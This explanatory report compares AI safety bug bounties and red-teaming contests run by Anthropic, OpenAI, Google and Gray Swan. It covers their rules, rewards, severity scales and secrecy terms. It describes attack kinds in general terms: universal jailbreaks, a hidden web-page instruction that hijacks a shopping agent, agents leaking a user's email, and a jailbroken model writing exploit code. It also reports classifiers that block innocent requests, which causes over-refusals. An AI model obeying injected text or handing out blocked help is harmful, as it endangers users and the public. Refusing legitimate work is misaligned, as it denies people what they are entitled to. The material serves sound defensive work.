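# Anthropic's safety bug bounties compared with other AI bounty and red-teaming programs

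## Bug bounties, red teaming and the programs compared

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw in a product. Software companies have used bounties since the 1990s to find security holes before criminals do. AI companies adopted the practice, and from 2024 some began to pay for ways of getting a model to give help that its makers want it to refuse, a kind of flaw with no close counterpart in ordinary software. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has run several such programs, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its own. Google pays for flaws in its AI products under different rules. Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, runs public contests funded by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

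### From published rules to payment

A company that opens a bounty first publishes rules on which systems people may attack, which flaws count, and what testers must not do. Researchers report the flaws they find, and the company pays if its staff can reproduce them.

Anthropic's May 2026 rules for the bounty on its infrastructure and code require each report to include steps that staff can repeat and a working demonstration. Anthropic may close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or from an AI. When two people report the same flaw, only the first reproducible report earns a bounty, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn one bounty. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days and to take no legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. The second promise, which security researchers call a safe harbor, matters to them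 because probing someone else's computers without permission is often a crime.

Axios' August 2024 report *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* gives the two usual reasons for paying. Outsiders find bugs that the company missed, and the money gives hackers a reason to report bugs rather than exploit them.

Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, a company whose platform hosts bounty rules and receives reports for many organizations. Anthropic has separate programs there for security vulnerabilities and for weaknesses in the systems that block dangerous requests to Claude. Testers in the security program must open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and tag their traffic with their HackerOne name, which helps Anthropic confirm their reports.

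Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its owner can find the weaknesses before an attacker does. Everyone who enters a bug bounty is red teaming in this sense, but the company pays only for successful attempts. When a company hires red teamers, it pays for their time, chooses them itself and can ask for a full account of what they tried, including what failed. A bounty draws in more people with more unusual ideas, but one that brings no reports is hard to interpret because the company may not know how hard anyone tried. AI companies can partly get around this because the attempts run on their own systems. For example, Anthropic reported about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort in a public bounty held before the June 2026 launch of the model Claude Fable 5, according to SC Media.

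Government bodies as well as commercial firms do invited red teaming. Under agreements with each, Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test several versions of its safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

A prize contest has a fixed prize pool and a closing date, and the entrants compete for the money. The main example is Gray Swan's Arena, an online platform where people win prizes by breaking AI models. In its October 2026 competition, new attack scenarios came out each week until November 2, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Sponsors know in advance what a contest will cost them, unlike companies that run open-ended bounties.

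In practice the categories overlap. OpenAI's first biology bounty reserved its top reward for the first person to succeed, as in a contest. Gray Swan invites its best contestants to work on real testing engagements. It also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

### Jailbreaks, injections and classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Suppose a bookshop instructs its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer who finds a wording that gets the bot to name the murderer in one detective story has found a jailbreak. If the same wording gets the ending of every novel in the shop, the jailbreak is universal.

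Nobody can try every possible request, so companies use a fixed set of questions to test whether a jailbreak is universal. In its 2024 bounty, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) also used ten questions, on biological and chemical risks, and offered its top reward for a single prompt that succeeded on all ten when entered in a fresh chat.

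In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. An agent is a model that browses, runs programs or otherwise acts on someone's behalf. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. For example, a customer might ask the bookshop's agent to read some reviews and choose a birthday present. One of the review pages contains an instruction, invisible to people, to pick a particular cookbook, and the agent chooses that book. The same method can be used to steal data, so it worries companies whose agents can open a user's email.

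A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous exchanges. In the bookshop example, it would be a second program that reads every question and draft reply and stops any reply that gives away an ending. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request, a different Claude model answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

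Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and the company chooses which mistake it prefers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. This annoys customers, and Anthropic has since made the blocking less strict. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. Outsiders can hardly check such a claim except by attacking the system, which a bounty pays them to do.

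The margin also means that many jailbreaks achieve very little, because someone who gets past the classifier may reach only harmless material that it was blocking as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and Anthropic usually rates it as low to moderate in severity because it unlocks nothing else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior.

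The argument for worrying most about universal jailbreaks is that a serious attacker needs a lot of help. Making a weapon takes many correct answers about different steps, while a single harmful answer may be wrong or already in a library. An attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one for each step, which takes time and gives the company more chances to detect the attempts. A universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and the finder can then share it with people who could never have found it themselves. In its draft scale for jailbreak severity, Anthropic similarly says that a broad technique is more likely to cover every stage of a multi-stage hacking attack, and that the attacker can reuse it on other targets.

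The draft scale gives no weight to a jailbreak, however broad, that takes the attacker no further than existing tools would. It also lets Anthropic raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if its single output is harmful enough, for example if it reveals an unknown, critical vulnerability in widely used software.

A narrow jailbreak can have large consequences for other reasons too. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. By then the US government had learned of the report and put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for every user until July 1. The company and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic responded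 with the draft severity scale and a new HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help.

### Safety bounties and security bounties

All three companies also run ordinary security bounties, which are easy to confuse with the safety programs. A security bounty covers flaws in the company's websites, accounts and code, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's chats. A safety bounty covers harm that comes through the AI's own behavior, which can happen even when all the code works as intended.

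Anthropic draws the line sharply. Its security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model, and the rules send people who find them to a separate email address. (In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) also closed an older channel for vulnerability reports and moved it into the security bounty.)

This exclusion was normal for a long time. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in 2024 that many developers' bounties excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly accepted that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent". A company that paid for every jailbreak would have been paying to learn what it already knew. Restricting the reward to universal jailbreaks made the bounty affordable and successful reports informative.

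Prompt injection can be a security flaw or a safety flaw. When Google published its criteria for AI flaws in 2023, it accepted injections that alter a victim's account and excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session, so the test was whether the attack harmed someone else. OpenAI (2026) included hijacked agents in a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts harmful flaws even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its safety and security teams sort the reports together and can move a report from either program to the other. The safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns, so a program's name doesn't reliably indicate what it pays for.

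### The programs from 2023 to 2026

Google moved first, by extending a security bounty to cover AI. It is less clear who opened the first dedicated safety bounty. Axios reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. But Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published at the same time, mentions an invitation-only program that was already rewarding people for finding safety problems in its released models. In the expansion, participants would attack safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed, looking for universal jailbreaks.

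Anthropic then opened its classifiers to the general public for about a week in February 2025. In May, it returned to an invitation-only round, with an updated system and a mix of researchers from the 2024 program and new applicants (Anthropic, 2025). That round closed on May 18, and four days later its participants moved to a follow-up round on the new Claude Opus 4.

At first, each of OpenAI's biology bounties was a campaign for a single model. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the latest one into an ongoing private program that will cover its frontier models starting with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026).

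| Date | Operator | What people test | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Google | Google's AI products, within its existing bounty | Anyone |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safety classifiers | Invited researchers and accepted applicants |
| September 2024 | Gray Swan (Arena) | Chatbots from many companies | Anyone |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers, in a public demonstration | Anyone |
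| May 2025 | Anthropic | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then on Claude Opus 4 | Invited researchers and accepted applicants |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical safeguards of ChatGPT agent | Invited researchers and accepted applicants |
| Later in 2025 | OpenAI | Biological safeguards of GPT-5 | Accepted applicants |
| October 2025 | Google (AI Vulnerability Reward Program) | Google's AI products, in a program of their own | Anyone |
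| March 2026 | OpenAI (Safety Bug Bounty) | Hijacked agents and other abuse of OpenAI's products | Anyone |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Biological safeguards of GPT-5.5 | Accepted applicants |
| Before June 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards of Claude Fable 5, ahead of launch | Anyone in one bounty, a private group in another |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards of Fable 5 against help with hacking | Security researchers, through HackerOne |
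| July 2026 | OpenAI (Bio Bounty Program) | Biological safeguards of GPT-5.6 and later models | Accepted applicants, on a rolling basis |
| October 2026 | Gray Swan (Arena, relaunched) | AI agents, through indirect prompt injection | Anyone |

The earlier safety programs mostly tested whether a chatbot would say something dangerous, and the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. By 2026, several programs tested whether an agent would do something dangerous or whether a model would help with hacking. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that this has shrunk the pool of people able and willing to take part, because setting up an attack on an agent takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

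Anthropic does not appear to have announced another safety bounty since July 2026. *Security*, its running list of security news, has four entries from July 30 to December 2, and none is a bounty announcement. A private program might not appear there, since Anthropic could open one by writing to researchers it already knows. Anthropic's only public spending of this kind in those months was its share of the prize money for Gray Swan's October contest.

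## Which flaws each program pays for

All of these programs pay people for making an AI system misbehave, but they reward different kinds of misbehavior, so a report that earns the top reward in one program can earn nothing in another.

### The winning conditions

Anthropic's rounds for invited researchers in 2024 and 2025 both paid for universal jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic wanted new ones in high-risk domains, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In May 2025 it narrowed the target to CBRN topics. It shared detailed instructions only with the people it accepted, so the public announcement doesn't include a list of questions or a pass mark. When that round closed, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats.

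OpenAI's public terms are more exact. Like the earlier bounty for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat. The prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation, which makes sense because a jailbreak that is flagged every time is of limited use to a criminal. OpenAI also offered a smaller reward to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts, which is probably closer to how a patient attacker would work.

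OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, cut the list from ten questions to five, all on biology. It accepted attacks only on GPT-5.5 inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming app. It dropped the reward for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still pay something for a partial success. Whether five questions are easier than ten depends on the questions, which OpenAI left out of the announcement.

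Google pays for reports of flaws that could harm its users or the company. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the AI Vulnerability Reward Program covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model). It also covers attacks that persistently tamper with a victim's AI environment, unlock features on Google's servers without authorization, or persistently disable a service. It does not cover what an attacker gets the model to write in a private chat.

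SecurityWeek lists prompt injections and jailbreaks among Google's exclusions. Excluding injections is confusing because they are the obvious way to make an agent leak someone's data. Most likely, Google pays for the damage an injection causes, not for the injection itself. That would fit its 2023 criteria, under which Google accepted injections into any tool whose output decides something that directly affects a victim.

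OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty uses a similar test. It pays when an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful, as long as the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, for model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and for ways to evade account bans or controls against automated use. For any other harmful action by an agent, the researcher must show that the harm is plausible and material.

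Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, paid entrants for getting AI agents to break rules. Gray Swan released new target behaviors each week. Entrants tried to make an agent reveal confidential data, put an illegal or unethical goal ahead of its job, carry out an unauthorized transaction, or give help that its instructions prohibited. One of Gray Swan's examples is a homework helper that finishes a student's entire assignment. This isn't dangerous, but it counted because the operator had told the agent not to do it.

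Each entrant could score once per behavior on each model, and the model had to produce most of the offending content itself. AI judges ruled on entries immediately, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute heard appeals. The first person to break all of a week's targets on one model won a bonus. Like a universal-jailbreak rule, this bonus rewarded breadth, but the entrant could use a different attack for each target.

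Gray Swan also gave prizes for over-refusals, meaning harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused. None of the company bounties lists them, even though companies that set their classifiers cautiously know that this causes over-refusals.

### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google asks people to report jailbreaks through buttons in its products, but it objects to handling them through a bounty program. In the statement that SecurityWeek quotes, Google told researchers that its program is meant to encourage reports of security and abuse problems and to reward them promptly. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes Google as saying that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for AI companies before release, and Rich Barton-Cooper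 has reported jailbreaks to companies.

The argument seems to be that a bounty works when staff can confirm a single report, fix the flaw and pay, but staff learn very little from one bad chatbot answer. On this view, they improve the model by studying patterns across many reports, which takes a long time. Another worry, which does not appear in Google's quoted statements, is that if the supply of jailbreaks is endless, each payment buys one jailbreak and leaves the rest in place.

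Staff can't settle most jailbreaks as single reports. If a chatbot insults someone, for example, they have to decide how bad the answer was and whether it is likely to happen again. Anthropic's bounties remove most of that difficulty by using a fixed list of forbidden questions, so staff can rerun the prompt and see whether the model answers them all. Staff still have to judge how detailed an answer must be, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies do this with rubrics that entrants never see. Researchers can therefore be less sure than the company whether a universal jailbreak qualifies for payment.

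The claim that fixes take a long time looks weaker when the main safeguard is a classifier, because a company can retrain that small, separate system without retraining the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government acted on Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and announced it on June 30. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim, arguing that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

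But Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, flagged more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A company that patched every jailbreak this way could end up with a model that refuses a great deal of legitimate work. The approach also needs a clearly defined subject. Constitutional Classifiers cover a few specific harms, and a classifier for rudeness or bad advice would probably get in the way of normal conversation.

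Google is probably right that the supply of jailbreaks is endless. Anthropic says that making a model fully robust to them is "probably impossible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. Yet ordinary software never runs out of bugs either, and companies still pay for those. Anthropic makes the same comparison, though it acknowledges that software flaws are more straightforward to find and patch. The bounty is worth its cost if each fix makes the next jailbreak harder to find, so that successful reports become rarer. Otherwise, the company will keep paying for new jailbreaks indefinitely.

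Google's argument is good against paying for jailbreaks in general, but rather poor against paying for universal jailbreaks on a narrow, dangerous subject. OpenAI's rules roughly follow this distinction. For flaws outside the categories listed in its public bounty, OpenAI may pay if the flaw has a direct path to user harm and the report leads to "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to Google's reasoning. Its private biology program pays for some of the jailbreaks that the public bounty rejects.

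Google's position would also be stronger if its reporting buttons worked better. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgment and had no way to describe a method rather than a particular bad response. They could also report a legal problem through a form, with no promise of action. Someone with a universal jailbreak for weapons questions could not explain it through either route, so the buttons are a poor source of data on jailbreak trends.

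### Three invented reports

Suppose three researchers each have a flaw to report. The first got a chatbot to answer a polite question with an insult. The second found that a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent send its user's email to a stranger. The third has a single prompt that gets full answers to every biology question in the company's test. The table covers cases where the flaw is in the operator's own product, or for Gray Swan in a contest model, and the researcher has a place in any private program.

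| Program operator | Rude answer | Agent leaks email | Prompt defeats every biology question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Unclear | Yes, in its private CBRN program |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, in its public safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time | Yes, in its private biology program |
| Google | No | Probably, as data theft | No |
| Gray Swan (2025 agent contest) | No | Yes, if the leak was a listed target | No, unless it also broke a listed rule |

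Nobody pays for the insult. OpenAI even gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak result it will not reward.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's security bounty would cover the leaked email. Anthropic excludes the model's own responses from that bounty, and the rules don't mention prompt injection. It does accept reports about ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, so a leak that relied on a software flaw of that kind would probably qualify. If all the software worked as intended and Claude followed the wrong instructions, the report might fall outside the security bounty, and it would certainly fall outside a bounty for CBRN jailbreaks. It is strange for a company that sells agents to leave this vague, though Anthropic does help pay for such attacks by sponsoring Gray Swan's contests.

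The biology prompt could win the top reward at Anthropic or OpenAI, but the rules can still disqualify it. OpenAI's spring 2026 terms covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, so a prompt that beat the model in the ordinary ChatGPT app would not have counted. The terms also excluded prompts that worked only after some preliminary conversation.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

An all-or-nothing test suits weapons questions better than hacking questions, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things in hacking. Anthropic sorts security-related requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as writing exploits. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, though the safety margin still catches a large share of them, and it means to allow benign ones, such as fixing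 known bugs. The harm from a jailbreak might therefore range from trivial to disastrous.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, dated July 2026, rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) based on four axes. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Results that other tools already provide | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
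| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | A technique that is already public |

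The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and assigns CJS-0. Anthropic can raise the level afterwards but cannot lower it. It might raise the level if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise. Capability gain is about hacking, and it is low if the model produces so many false leads that only an expert could pick out the good ones. Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, so a jailbreak could give an expert hacker something new and still be very difficult to reproduce.

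Because the rating counts discoverability, a technique scores higher once someone has published it. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a bad basis for rewards, because a researcher who kept a technique private would earn less than one who carelessly published it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, disclosed in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021 would have rated as more severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so the jailbreak would have given attackers something new.

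By this logic the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0 as well, since weaker models could match it in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic wasn't neutral, because it was arguing that the finding was minor while it worked on the scale. But Google had already used the same principle in its 2023 criteria, when it refused to pay for harm that was possible with other tools. One of Google's examples was finding a vulnerability in open-source software that public analysis tools could also find.

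The baseline includes other companies' models, which creates a harder problem. As those models get better at hacking, the same jailbreak of Claude gets a lower rating, even though attackers overall have become more capable. If every company rates its jailbreaks against other companies' models, a dangerous ability that several models share could get a low rating at every company.

The HackerOne program that came with the scale accepts reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as "uncompensated". Strictly speaking, it is a reporting channel and not a bug bounty. The lack of payment conflicts with an argument they attribute to Anthropic, that without well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell one on the black market.

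The scale is not yet an industry standard. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its program for using its strongest models in cyberdefense, although Google's own bounty does not pay for jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the Forum may well have built on the draft, but it is unclear whether its version replaces Anthropic's. No company appears to set its rewards by either scale.

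## Rewards, access and secrecy

OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, double what it offered before July 2026 and the most that any of these programs offers for a single jailbreak. Anthropic's maximum has risen more slowly, from $15,000 in 2024. The table lists the maximum reward for one finding separately from prize pools shared by contest winners.

| Program | Date | Most for one finding | Shared prize pool |
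|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited researchers | August 2024 | $15,000 | – |
| Anthropic, public demo | February 2025 | $20,000 | – |
| Anthropic, invited researchers | May 2025 | $25,000 | – |
| Anthropic, private program | 2026 | $35,000 (from a forum post) | – |
| OpenAI, biology bounties for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | August 2025 to July 2026 | $25,000 | – |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | From July 2026 | $50,000 | – |
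| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | From October 2025 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | – |
| Gray Swan, agent contest | March and April 2025 | – | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, relaunched Arena | October 2026 | – | $300,000 |
| OpenAI, security bounty | From November 2026 | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | – |

The $35,000 figure is the least certain. It comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round was still open. The $25,000 figure for May 2025 is more certain because it appears in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

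Gray Swan split the $171,800 in the table among 161 people, whereas OpenAI might pay $172,000 to one person for one exceptionally serious security flaw. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the $100,000 base reward for such flaws stayed the same in November. OpenAI raised the ordinary reward ranges, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average, and added bonuses for high-quality reports and for loyal researchers. A critical flaw in ChatGPT that isn't exceptional can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, so OpenAI offers more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical security flaws.

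### Money offered and money paid

A company can advertise a high maximum reward and pay nothing if nobody claims it. Nobody claimed Anthropic's $15,000 in 2024 because no participant found a universal jailbreak. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward, it did not report whether anyone had won the earlier one. OpenAI's terms can also discourage testers. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and offered $10,000 to the first team that succeeded with several prompts. A tester who suspected that somebody had already won had little reason to continue.

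OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when the forum post appeared, and the average payment over the preceding three months was $250, the program's minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. It's also possible that few people know about the program, or that OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected.

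Google's payments are larger and better documented. It paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*, or about 5% of what it paid for all vulnerabilities. The site attributes $390,000 of the AI payments to the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened in October, leaving $500,000 for other AI payments. The new program's share is uncertain, however, because SecurityWeek reported at the launch that researchers had earned a little over $430,000 for AI flaws up to that point. Both figures could be right if Google paid for some older reports late, or if the $890,000 includes AI flaws in the Chrome browser, which has its own bounty.

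Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives no total for AI rewards, but it does cover a live hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025. Participants filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000, or about $5,700 per report. The event was invitation-only, and its participants earned nearly half of what Google paid for AI reports that year. If SecurityWeek's total includes the Tokyo event, everyone else who had reported an AI flaw by October 2025 shared very little. Payments rose sharply after the dedicated program opened, perhaps because its rules made the scope and reward amounts clearer.

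### Anthropic's public demo

Anthropic first opened its jailbreak testing to the public in a demo that ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by an updated version of the Constitutional Classifiers. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants passed a level by getting a detailed answer.

Anthropic offered no reward for the first two days of the challenge. On February 5, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

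The demo drew 13,960 people, but Anthropic's main results cover only the 339 who passed at least one level. These 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic used this filter to measure how the system held up against people with some jailbreaking experience. Four people or teams passed every level, so the filter raises the success rate from about one in 3,500 users to about one in 85.

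All four participants who passed all eight levels did so on the sixth or seventh day. Prizes were not offered until the third day, so the effect of the money can't be separated from the effect of having more time.

Valen Tagliabue finished first and won the $10,000. The $20,000 went to a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, for the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline, because it had to include parts of the last answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. Andres Aldana also passed every level. Tagliabue and Aldana each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic also rewarded Senft-Grupp and Aldana, bringing the total to $55,000, almost twice what it had promised.

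Claude graded the submissions automatically, and the grading sometimes went wrong. It checked whether each answer shared enough detail with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, presumably because the text looked dangerous. Most people resubmitted after a refusal. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. It also regraded the two entrants who had stalled on the last question, and neither won. These errors probably didn't change the main result, though someone who hit a refusal on the fourth question may have given up.

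Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack for two reasons. The grader told entrants almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who keep triggering them and retrain the classifiers once it discovered a weakness.

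Both points are fair, but the time limit worked in Anthropic's favor. A determined attacker can keep going for months, and in the demo all of the successes came in the last two days.

### Fifteen dollars an hour

The $55,000 works out to about $15 an hour over 3,700 hours. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, entrants made 1.8 million attempts and broke the models 62,000 times for $171,800, which is less than ten cents per attempt and about $2.77 per break. The sponsors evidently got a lot of testing for their money, but these averages shouldn't be read as wages or prices.

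Unlike workers on a wage, nearly all of the 339 counted participants in the demo earned nothing for their hours, and many had started before there was any prize. Average pay falls below $6 an hour if the calculation includes the 10,000 or more hours that all users spent.

Gray Swan spread its money more widely, but the ten highest-ranked entrants still took about $53,700, close to a third of the pool. The largest individual total, $9,262, went to the fourth-place entrant, because there were separate prizes for things like being the first to break a particular model. Gray Swan also gave the top ten fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute, which may have been worth more to some of them than the cash (Gray Swan, 2025).

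Gray Swan didn't pay by the break, so one more would have cost it nothing. The breaks also varied widely in importance, from a homework helper doing too much of a student's work to an agent giving away confidential data. The $20,000 that Anthropic paid for one universal jailbreak is a better guide to what a company will pay for a serious finding, although Anthropic set that figure itself, with no other buyers bidding. Besides the list of breaks, the AI companies among the sponsors received the complete set of attacks, which they can reuse to test later models.

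### Who gets in

Anyone can report to Google's AI program or OpenAI's public safety bounty. Anthropic opens its security bounty to all researchers except those on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions. The private jailbreak programs are much more selective. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and in 2025 it also invited people from a vetted list of biology red teamers. For its May 2025 round, Anthropic wanted new applicants to be experienced red teamers or to have shown they could find jailbreaks.

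This creates a problem for newcomers, who need a record of finding jailbreaks before they can join the programs where people build one. The forum post suggests letting applicants without a record show their skills in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. Gray Swan already does something similar in its relaunched Arena, which has beginner challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson told Kahn that an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. Arena entrants must direct any AI agent they are testing, and Gray Swan bans people who ignore an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

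The main privilege of a private program is early access, which lets Anthropic fix weaknesses in its classifiers before customers rely on them. Gray Swan's private arenas sometimes let participants work on models without safeguards, which the public Arena never does.

Anthropic says it limits entry so that its staff can give participants timely feedback. In 2024 it said it planned to open the program more broadly later. It did so with the February 2025 demo, but only for a week.

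### What testers may publish

OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5 bounty covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Participants in OpenAI's current program also have to sign an agreement, and so do those in Anthropic's, according to the forum post.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A successful test produces the text that the safeguards exist to block, so publishing the transcript could give strangers weapons information. Publishing the prompt alone would let others repeat the attack until the company fixed the weakness. The test questions are sensitive too, because people who knew them could tune a prompt to them, and a pass would then be weak evidence of how the safeguards handle anything else. Vetting testers also makes sense, because a tester who succeeds learns something dangerous.

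These arguments justify hiding prompts, answers and questions, but not how many people took part, how long they tried, how many succeeded or why the company rejected a report. Anthropic published most of that for its demo, along with the winners' names and its own grading mistakes, even though the demo dealt with chemical weapons. An agreement that covers all communications could also stop a tester from complaining publicly about an unfair rejection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objection to hidden grading rubrics is therefore more serious in a private program, where participants may not be free to discuss their results with each other.

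Shayne Longpre and colleagues make the broader case for openness in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want AI companies to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise legal protection to people who look for them in good faith. They also propose a standard report form and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

The proposal for sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. Anthropic's security rules let researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, and Anthropic promises never to restrict this. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5 covered all findings, so a participant who found that a prompt also defeated a competitor's model might have needed permission to warn that competitor. Requiring permission seems backwards when the flaw could help someone build a biological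 weapon.
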